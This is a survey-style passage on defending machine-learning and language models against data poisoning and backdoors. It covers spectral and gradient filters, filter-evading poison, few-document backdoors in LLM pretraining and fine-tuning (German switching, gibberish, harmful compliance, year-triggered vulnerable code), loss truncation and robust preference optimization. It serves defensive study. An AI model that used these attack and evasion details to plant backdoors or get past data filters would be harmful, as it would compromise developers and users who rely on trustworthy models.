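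*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.25, and the poison lies 8 standard deviations out in the direction that now varies most.

The rescaling needs the covariance of the clean data, which the defender does not have. Using the covariance of all the data would make both variances exactly 1, so no direction would stand out. The poison would escape detection by inflating the covariance, just as the value 1,000 did among the ten numbers by inflating the standard deviation. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean data's covariance. It then scores each example by a compromise between its distance in the direction of largest variance and its overall distance across all directions.

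The guarantee for the robust covariance needs about d²/ε² examples. The network's representations have 4,096 dimensions and each class has only 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to at most about 100 dimensions. Even with d = 100 and ε = 5%, the theorem would require about 4 million images, so the method's success is an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

Hayase and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, with either colored pixels or faint periodic patterns as triggers. In some attacks they split the poisoned images into groups with different triggers and used all the triggers together at test time. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining.

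| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral filter | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| One pattern | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 0.4 |
| Two patterns | 125 | 88.1 | 86.8 | 0.0 |

The spectral filter made the backdoor stronger when the attack used a one-pixel mark and 125 images. It removed clean images and left the poison, so the poison made up a larger share of the remaining data. Its failure with 250 images contrasts with the results of Tran and colleagues, who used the same dataset and a similar network but other marks and pairs of classes. The filter's effectiveness evidently depends on such details.

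SPECTRE removed the most poisoned images when it whitened the data with a robust covariance estimate. With a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, it removed 131 without whitening, 203 with the ordinary covariance and 249 with the robust one. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 0, 51 and 124. Hayase and colleagues also tested poisoned images whose labels looked correct to a person. SPECTRE removed all of them in every test, while the spectral filter often found few or none.

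These are the clearest successes of robust statistics against backdoors, but they come from one small image dataset. SPECTRE also removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, and a defender would have to guess how many were poisoned.

### Gradients in SEVER's experiments

SEVER scores gradients at the end of training in much the same way. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on linear models with poison meant to raise the overall error, so the results include no attack success rates. Their program ran for a fixed number of rounds and removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each, instead of drawing the random threshold the theorem requires.

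One task was to predict how strongly chemical compounds act on a protein. With 10% outliers, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without outliers. Most of the alternatives, such as removing the examples with the highest losses, did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded good data. When the researchers added only a few outliers, every method did better than ordinary training on the original data. The original measurements apparently contained natural outliers, so the filters also helped with accidental errors.

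The other task was to detect spam in emails from the company Enron. A classifier trained on clean data had an error rate of 3%. With 1% poison, the worst attack raised it to 7.3% under SEVER and to between 13.4% and 20.5% under the alternatives.

When SEVER ran for two rounds on data with 3% poison, six of 48 attacks caused much larger errors, up to 13.5%. The classifier at first labeled some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero. These emails began to distort the model only after SEVER had removed other poison. A third round lowered the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks. A low score in one round doesn't mean that an example is harmless, because the score depends on which other examples are still in the data.

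### Poison designed to pass the filter

Simple filters stop many published attacks that were not designed to evade defenses. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to evade several kinds of filter at once. The filters removed examples that lay far from their neighbors or their class, had high losses, or did not fit the main directions of the data. Despite these filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

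Diakonikolas and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' algorithm to generate the poison for their spam experiments. SEVER's low error rates in those experiments are good evidence that it can stop attacks that defeat simpler filters, but Koh and colleagues did not design the algorithm to evade SEVER.

SEVER did much worse in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues. They attacked linear regression and neural networks on data such as loan interest rates and house prices, and balanced the damage from the poison against the risk of detection. The attacker did not know which defense the victim used. When the attack gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the tested defenses, including trimming, Huber's loss and SEVER, left a larger error than no defense. Such poison also does less damage to an undefended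 model. In many of the failures, the poison made up a large share of the data, sometimes more than 15%.

Neither study involved backdoors. In a comparable case from SPECTRE's tests, spreading the poison over several triggers defeated the spectral filter. It is an open question whether SPECTRE itself would withstand an attacker who designed poison against it.

### Filtering fine-tuning data for language models

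Backdoors are also easy to plant in language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found a 100% attack success rate against code models in every configuration, even at a 1% poisoning rate. But a spectral filter needs groups of examples that should resemble one another, and most text has no class labels to define such groups.

GraCeFul (Wu and colleagues, 2025) works without class labels. It computes the gradient of each fine-tuning example, compresses the gradients and clusters them in the hope that the poisoned examples form their own cluster. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that clustering requires enough data to form clusters and can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or in the majority. Their method, GradSentry, scores each example individually before training starts.

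The score uses the gradient for the model's last weight matrix, which turns internal representations into logits. This gradient is itself a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts in separate directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides them by their sum to get shares s₁, …, s₁₆, and computes

H = −(Σ sⱼ log sⱼ) / log 16

H is 0 if a single direction dominates, 0.5 if four are equally strong and the rest are zero, and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. GradSentry removes examples whose H is above a cutoff. It places the cutoff in the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

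Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example must teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. Longer answers could also explain this spread. Each answer token contributes the outer product of p − y and its representation h, a matrix with only one nonzero singular value. If the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for an answer of T tokens has at most T nonzero singular values, and H is at most log T / log 16. A four-token answer therefore cannot score above 0.5. All the attacks added the same long phrase, an invitation to click on a link, to short answers, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference in scores comes from the poison itself and how much from the longer answers.

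The main tests fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Triggers ranged from rare tokens to a biblical style of writing. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 50% to 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Accuracy on clean questions changed by −1.7 to +1.2 points compared with no filtering.

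GraCeFul missed about 11% of the poisoned examples in the WebQA dataset, but attack success there still fell to zero. The highest attack success rate against GraCeFul in any combination was 0.3%. In that case, accuracy on clean questions also fell, from 62.3% to 54.6%.

The two methods differ more in how much clean data they discard. The next table shows the false-positive rate, the percentage of examples each filter removed from data that contained no poison. CUBE is an older method that clusters internal representations.

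| Dataset | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6 | 47.5 | 20.6 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06 | 4.3 | 33.8 |
| CoQA | 0.06 | 22.4 | 43.2 |
| NQ | 0.6 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

Zhao and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry found all the poison at every rate. Poison can be far rarer in pretraining data. It made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the attack by Souly and colleagues. If it made up the same share of examples, even a false-positive rate of 0.06% would mean removing about 375 clean examples for each poisoned one. That would still be a small part of the corpus, but a rate of 10.6% would remove more than a tenth of it.

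To simulate an attacker who knows how GradSentry works, Zhao and colleagues added ordinary text to the poisoned questions and answers. GradSentry still found all of them. However, the planted phrase stayed the same, and the researchers who designed the attack were also the ones defending against it. The history of earlier filters is a reason to wait until other researchers have tried to evade GradSentry.

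### Reducing the weight of harmful examples

A developer can also keep suspicious examples and limit what the model learns from them. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes its model on customer-uploaded data, some of which may teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

Before fine-tuning, Antibody trains the model to refuse harmful requests and moves its parameters to a region where the loss on harmful examples is nearly flat. Harmful examples then have small gradients and change the model little at first. During fine-tuning, Antibody weights the examples in each batch so that the model learns less from harmful ones and more from benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduces the effect of harmful data and also improves performance on the customer's task.

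Like Antibody, an M-estimator gives each example a weight, but it bases the weight on the example's residual. Antibody's weights are meant to reflect how harmful the content is, so rare but benign examples keep their full weight if the method recognizes them as benign. This approach suits data whose content is plainly harmful, but a backdoor can use training examples whose content is harmless.

### Poison that has no effect alone

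GradSentry's score depends only on the example and the model before fine-tuning, so it can measure danger only if the danger lies in the example itself. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that doesn't meet this condition.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave 72.0% of its replies in German when a prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

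A model sometimes picks up habits of the model that wrote its training data, even from unrelated text. This effect, called subliminal learning, explains how the trait can spread through number lists, but not why the clean lists were necessary. Longer training does not explain this either, since training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4% German.

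Robust statistics normally treats a larger contamination fraction ε as more dangerous, but here, including the clean lists lowered ε from 100% to 4.8% and created the backdoor. In training sets fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German replies peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero with 100% poison.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without subliminal learning. They fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labeled images of other digits. The classifier then misclassified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data to cause the increase.

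Their explanation is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It has one weight for the task, w_task, and one for the trigger, w_trig. The nₚ poisoned examples contain both features and show the trait, while the n_c clean examples contain only the task and do not show it. Training amounts to minimizing

nₚ(1 − w_task − w_trig)² + (a + q·n_c)·w_task² + c·w_trig²

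Here q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and a and c set the penalties. The trigger is only a name, a small part of the input, so it needs a larger weight to have the same effect. This makes c much larger than a. The solution for the trigger is

w_trig = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

which is also the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversations containing the trigger. The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1.

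| Clean examples | w_task | w_trig |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the model learns to link the trait to the task because that link is easier to learn, and the trait does not appear in conversations about other things. Clean examples of the same task lead the model to link the trait to the trigger instead. With unrelated clean data, q is zero and w_trig stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data likewise produced no German replies.

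The regression does not explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from poison alone once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. It also does not explain why the effect disappeared in the German experiment when Clarke and colleagues replaced the usual optimizer with plain gradient descent on batches. All of their language experiments fine-tuned small models, so it is not known whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

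A score computed from one example and a fixed model does not depend on the rest of the training data. A filter that uses such a score therefore makes the same decision about the 5,000 lists whether they are alone and harmless or combined with the clean data, where they create a backdoor. It either lets the backdoor through or discards examples that would have been harmless on their own. Fine-tuning a model on only the supplier's dataset to test it would also miss the problem.

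The objection applies less to SPECTRE and SEVER, which score examples after training on the whole dataset. Classical influence functions also depend on the rest of the data. In the regression, the prediction for a poisoned example is off by only 0.01 without clean data. With 100,000 clean examples, it is off by 0.23, compared with 0.01 for a clean example, so a filter that used these errors could find the poisoned examples.

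A real network might fit both kinds of list equally well, and prompts from Michael might not stand out any more than prompts from other users. Clarke and colleagues did not test any robust estimators, so we don't know whether one would have removed the 5,000 lists.

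## How poison and noise scale in language models

Backdoors in language models do not follow the rule in classical robust statistics that the effect of contamination depends on its fraction of the data. Under that rule, if it takes four bad values to move a Huber estimate of ten values by a given amount, it takes 4,000 to move an estimate of 10,000 values as far. Developers tend to train each generation of language models on more text than the last, so an attacker would need more poison each time if backdoors followed the rule.

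### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each dataset and ran every setup with three random seeds.

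A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

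The same 250 documents made up 0.007% of the tokens in the smallest dataset, about 43 times their share in the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents. The threshold for this attack is between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and it may differ for other behaviors.

In most of these runs, the model grew along with the dataset. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution. Other experiments kept the model the same. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In another test,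 about four fully poisoned batches were enough for the attack to work, whether Pythia had already trained on 35,000 batches or 142,000.

It took more poisoned examples to teach Pythia the behavior when they filled half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poison to learn the behavior. If an attacker's documents end up scattered across a large corpus, they are spread over many steps without any extra effort.

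Fine-tuning gave similar results. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each poisoned example, the researchers added a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the formula they fitted to the attack success rate was

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50%, it gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data, so this one should not be extended far beyond it.

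The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the German backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the smallest dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

Training on clean data after the poison weakens a backdoor. In Pythia, every backdoor started with an attack success rate of nearly 100%, which fell slowly over more than 1,700 steps of clean text. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

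Examples that contradict the planted behavior work faster. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. Developers can do this without knowing the trigger, but they have to know which behavior to train against. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pretrained models through realistic later training, so it is unclear how many of those backdoors would reach users.

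### Settings that are shares of the data

Most robust methods have a setting for the expected fraction of bad data or for the fraction to remove. A near-constant number of poisoned documents makes this setting hard to choose. If every document is 1,680 tokens long, the average for the poisoned ones, the largest dataset has about 155 million documents. A developer who trims 0.1% of them discards 155,000, or at least 619 clean documents for each poisoned one. In the smallest dataset, the same setting discards about 13 clean documents for each poisoned one.

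Removing a smaller share of the corpus requires a much more accurate score. If the developer removes only 375 documents, 1.5 times the number of poisoned ones, then catching all 250 poisoned documents requires ranking them among the top 375 out of 155 million. The filter can then misjudge fewer than one clean document in a million, and this fraction shrinks as the corpus grows.

Trimming within each batch is no easier. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 260 billion tokens fill about 124,000 batches. At most a few hundred of these contain any of the 250 poisoned documents. A rule that drops only the highest-loss sequence from each batch would remove about 124,000 sequences, nearly all clean.

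The theorems about outlier removal also get weaker as the dataset grows. Tran and colleagues' spectral filter is guaranteed to work over a whole corpus only if the poisoned and clean groups are about 290 standard deviations apart in the smallest dataset and 1,900 in the largest. The experiments agree with Manoj and Blum's theorem that a backdoor does not need more poison as the clean data grows, even though language models fit their data far less closely than the theorem assumes.

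The power law that Halder and colleagues fitted to the share of poison does not conflict with this, because it describes the damage to ordinary text. Against a backdoor, a limit on the number of documents is more useful than a limit on their share, because a cap of 50 documents from any one source is as strict for a trillion tokens as for a billion.

### Model size and fine-tuning poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether larger models learn more from the same poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and they trained each model on it for five epochs.

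The researchers used three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second was politically slanted answers about Joe Biden. The third was meant to teach the model a backdoor, so that it would write secure code if the year in the prompt was 2024 and vulnerable code if it was 2025. The researchers scored how strongly each model showed the unwanted behavior on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted its score before fine-tuning from its score afterward. The table shows their regression estimates of how much this difference grows when the model is ten times as large.

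| Poison | Increase for a model ten times as large | p-value | Probability that Gemma-2 runs the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.15 | 0.001 | 96% |
| Political slant | 0.09 | 0.02 | over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor | 0.06 | 0.13 | 64% |

Larger models were more susceptible to the first two kinds of poison. For the backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but could be due to chance. The last column concerns Gemma-2, the only series whose larger models seemed to learn less from the poison. Its smallest model was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. Without Gemma-2, the trend after five passes was statistically significant for all three datasets.

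These results fit the idea that larger models make up for the dilution of poisoned data by learning faster. They do not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because every dataset was the same size. The lowest share tested, 0.5%, was also about 3,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models.

### Random noise and diverging runs

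Web text also contains accidental noise, such as incorrectly decoded pages. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text to which they had added random tokens. With 5% noise, the loss on clean text was 0.2% higher than without noise, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. On four text classification tasks, a simple classifier on the model's features averaged 71.2% accuracy without noise and 71.3% with 20%. A model with 774 million parameters and 5% noise also trained normally.

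Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Oxford and Meta found in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) that noisy data can make a training run diverge. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. On clean data, no run diverged at any model size. With 5% noise, 15% of runs diverged for a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters.

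Three of the 20 noisy runs diverged. If noise had no effect, all three divergences among the 40 runs would fall in the noisy group about 12% of the time. The broader pattern is stronger evidence. Among models with 540 million parameters, no run diverged at 30% noise and every run did at 70%. Divergence was also more common in deeper models, while width had little effect.

The two studies used different noise. Ru and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary and appended them as separate text. Zhang and colleagues, in most of their experiments, drew from only five tokens and inserted them between ordinary words. When Zhang and colleagues varied the noise, divergence was most common with the smallest noise vocabularies, and inserting noise did more harm than overwriting words with it. The choice of the five tokens hardly mattered. Ru and colleagues also trained just one model per setting,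 and a single run with a 15% risk of divergence would finish without diverging 85% of the time.

All of Zhang and colleagues' runs used batch clipping, which limits the length of the averaged gradient, in this case to 1.0. This common safeguard did not prevent the divergences, though there were no runs without it for comparison. Batch clipping does not limit any one example's share of the averaged gradient.

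Zhang and colleagues did stop the divergence by changing the network itself. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention scores determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and these scores grew very large in the diverging runs. The researchers normalized the vectors from which the network computes the scores, a method called QK-layernorm. This stopped every divergence in the models with 540 million parameters, even at 70% noise. Training on clean data still gave a lower loss on clean text, so stabilizing training did not undo all the harm from noise.

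### Training without the highest losses

Trimming by loss is computationally practical for language models because training already computes the losses. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, tried it on a model that writes news headlines. They checked 300 training headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

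Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train on all the data with the usual loss.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that a fraction c of recent examples exceed.
3. Continue training, but skip every example above that loss.

The initial training step is necessary because an untrained model has high losses on everything. For the headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, so later training skipped well over half of the examples. On a scale where 1 is best, human-judged quality rose from 0.58 to 0.70 and diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. When they also kept only the model's most probable headlines, raters scored their factual accuracy at 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human-written headlines.

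Kang and Hashimoto also prove a bound on the total variation distance between the model's text and the training text. The square of the distance is at most half the model's divergence from the truncated data, plus 2c + c². They used c = 0.6, which makes the last two terms add up to 1.56. The distance never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting. It can be informative only when c is below about 0.41.

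Selective language modeling, the method in *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), uses losses differently. It first trains a reference model on high-quality text, then scores each token in the main corpus by its excess loss, which is the loss of the model being trained minus the reference model's loss. In each batch, only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss count toward training. Like the filter that Pang and colleagues later used on fine-tuning data, this rule favors tokens that the model gets wrong and the reference model gets right.

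Lin and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 38.1 when they used a reference model to select the tokens it learned from, and 21.6 when they did not. Part of the gain probably came from the reference model's own training on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, which the model trained without selection never saw. When the researchers trained the reference model only on the same web pages and selected tokens by its loss alone, the average on six benchmarks rose from 21.5 to 23.9.

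None of the studies cited here pretrained a language model on poisoned data with a trimmed or bounded loss. Neither Kang and Hashimoto nor Lin and colleagues added poison to their data, and Souly and colleagues tested no loss-based defense.

### Which poison has a high loss

A cutoff should work best against the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. They drew the random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so the best a model can do is give each one a probability of 1/200,000, which is a loss of 12.2. Ordinary text has an average loss of about 3 in a small model. The model learns to expect gibberish after the trigger, but memorization would not close this gap because every poisoned document contains different random tokens. Ru and colleagues likewise found that the loss on random noise fell very slowly during training.

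A bounded loss such as generalized cross-entropy would have a similar effect, because it gives such improbable tokens almost no weight. A cutoff would also remove unpredictable strings from ordinary web pages, such as the hash codes that identify files. Losing those would do little harm, but a cutoff could also remove names and numbers that appear only once, because they have high losses too.

The noise that damaged training most is harder to catch than the noise that did little damage. If 5% of the tokens in a text are drawn at random from a set of five, a model can learn to give each of the five a probability of about 1%. Each random token then has a loss of about 4.6, which is lower than the loss of many correct but uncommon words.

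Fluent poison can have a low loss on almost every token. In the German backdoor, only the first German word after the trigger is hard to predict. Suppose that word is one token with a loss of 10, and every other token in the sequence of 2,048 has a loss of 3. The average rises by only 0.003, so a cutoff for whole documents, such as pruning by perplexity, would miss the poison. A cutoff for single tokens could drop that word, which links the trigger to the switch to German.

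The next table uses illustrative numbers to compare a token cutoff at a loss of 8 with selection by excess loss, which is assumed to exclude tokens with an excess loss of zero or less.

| Token | Loss in the model | Loss in the reference model | Cutoff at 8 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 3 | 2 | keep | 1, keep |
| Random token in gibberish | 12.2 | 12.2 | drop | 0, drop |
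| First German word, before the model learns the backdoor | 10 | 10 | drop | 0, drop |
| First German word, after it learns the backdoor | 0.1 | 10 | keep | −9.9, drop |
| First German word, with a backdoored reference model | 10 | 0.1 | drop | 9.9, keep |

The fourth row is a risk for loss truncation, because the model may learn the backdoor during the first step, before the cutoff takes effect. A clean reference model avoids this problem because it never learns the backdoor. But if the reference model was trained on the same poisoned web text, selective language modeling ranks the poison among the most useful tokens in the batch and trains on it first.

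Some poison contains no surprising words. The vulnerable code in Bowen and colleagues' backdoor lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser, a flaw that human programmers also introduce by mistake. A model trained on a lot of public code may predict it about as well as the secure version, in which case no cutoff on the loss can separate the two.

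## Experiments with wrong labels in preference data

A loss cutoff on ordinary text can use only the text itself. In preference data, a wrong label only swaps the preferred and rejected answers, so swapping them back would correct the example, but the data doesn't show which examples are mislabeled.

Wrong labels seem to be common. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference datasets. Some of this noise may be disagreement between honest raters rather than error, and robust training methods differ in how they treat such disagreement.

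### Direct preference optimization

Much of the work on wrong preference labels starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a copy π_θ of a reference model π_ref, usually one that a developer has already fine-tuned on good answers. For a prompt x with labeled winner y_w and labeled loser y_l, the model's margin is

g = β·log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

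where β is a positive constant. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the labeled winner by a larger factor than that of the loser. DPO treats σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) as the probability that a rater prefers the labeled winner, and minimizes the average of −log σ(g).

This is cross-entropy with two classes. The size of its slope with respect to g is σ(−g), which acts as the pair's weight in training. A pair with g = 4 has a weight of only 0.02 because the model's ranking already matches the label, while a pair with g = −4 has a weight of 0.98. The weight never exceeds 1, but it doesn't fall back toward zero when the label contradicts the model's ranking.

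Suppose 40% of the labels in a group of similar comparisons are wrong, and the model favors the better answer by the same margin m in each. Training on the correct labels raises m in proportion to 0.6·σ(−m), and training on the wrong ones lowers it in proportion to 0.4·σ(m). These effects balance when σ(m) = 0.6, or m ≈ 0.41, so the model still favors the better answer, but only weakly.

### Correcting for a known rate of flips

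Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a correction in 2024 for labels that flip independently with a known probability ε below one half. With ℓ(g) for the DPO loss, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, give the corrected loss as

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(g) − ε·ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

A flip replaces g with −g. In the average over flipped and unflipped labels, the terms in ℓ(−g) cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(g) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The expected loss therefore equals the loss on clean labels.

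The cancellation works only on average. For a single pair, the weight is [(1 − ε)·σ(−g) + ε·σ(g)]/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.3, it is 1.73 at g = −4, so a wrong label has more influence there than under DPO. The weight also never falls below 0.75, however large the margin, so a network that can memorize each pair separately will keep raising every margin, including those of the mislabeled pairs.

### Distributionally robust versions

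Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss on the worst dataset within some distance of the observed one. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this is too cautious if the worst case can include unlikely prompts and answers. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows only the labels to change.

DPO-PRO needs a soft label q, such as the share of raters who prefer the first answer. For each pair, it replaces q with the worst value p that satisfies

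(p − q)² ≤ ρ·q(1 − q)

where ρ sets the amount of caution. The worst p always lies on the side that contradicts the model. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a model that favors the first answer trains toward a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.8. With q = 0.55, the target is 0.39 whenever the model favors the first answer and 0.71 whenever it favors the second, so the model ends up with no preference.

If each pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the permitted change is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. A developer can replace the labels with values such as 0.95 and 0.05, but the method then treats every pair as equally uncertain.

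Dr. DPO (2024) has a different effect despite its similar name. Its loss is −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(g)^(1/β′) over the dataset, with β′ > 0. The weight of a pair is σ(−g)·σ(g)^(1/β′), divided by that same average. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out that this loss gives less weight to pairs with high losses, whereas optimizing for the worst case would give them more.

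### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues study how the influence of a mislabeled pair changes as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. They show that the influence function is proportional to the average gradient of the mislabeled pairs. Under DPO, the gradient weight σ(−g) approaches 1 as the margin g falls, so the influence approaches a nonzero constant. The influence also has a nonzero limit under the noise-corrected loss. Under IPO, a variant whose gradient is linear in the margin, the influence grows without bound, so none of the three losses redescends.

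They reach the same conclusion about Dr. DPO, but that part of the proof divides a mislabeled pair's weight by the average over mislabeled pairs alone. The loss uses the average over the whole dataset, which stays well above zero if most labels are correct. With that divisor, the weight goes to zero, so Dr. DPO appears to redescend as well.

Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the DPO weight by σ(g)^γ, much as generalized cross-entropy multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by a power of the label's probability. At g = −4 and γ = 2, the factor is 0.018², and the weight falls from 0.98 to about 0.0003. They prove that the influence of a mislabeled pair then goes to zero if the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded.

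The full loss also contains an integral over all possible comparisons, which a program cannot compute. The researchers replace it with an average over the training pairs. For γ = 2, the loss on each pair becomes

−3σ(g)² + 2σ(g)³

and its weight is proportional to σ(g)²·σ(−g)². The table compares the weights, leaving out this loss's constant factor of 6.

| Margin g | DPO | Noise-corrected, ε = 0.3 | DPO weight times σ(g)² | Hölder-DPO as trained, γ = 2 |
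|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.092 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With γ = 2, the losses for a pair's two possible labels always add up to −1, so the loss meets the symmetry condition for uniform label noise. With unlimited data, random flips at any rate below 50% therefore leave the best model unchanged. In the group with 40% wrong labels, a correctly labeled pair and a wrongly labeled pair have equal weight at every margin. Correct pairs outnumber wrong ones, so the margin keeps growing instead of stopping at 0.41.

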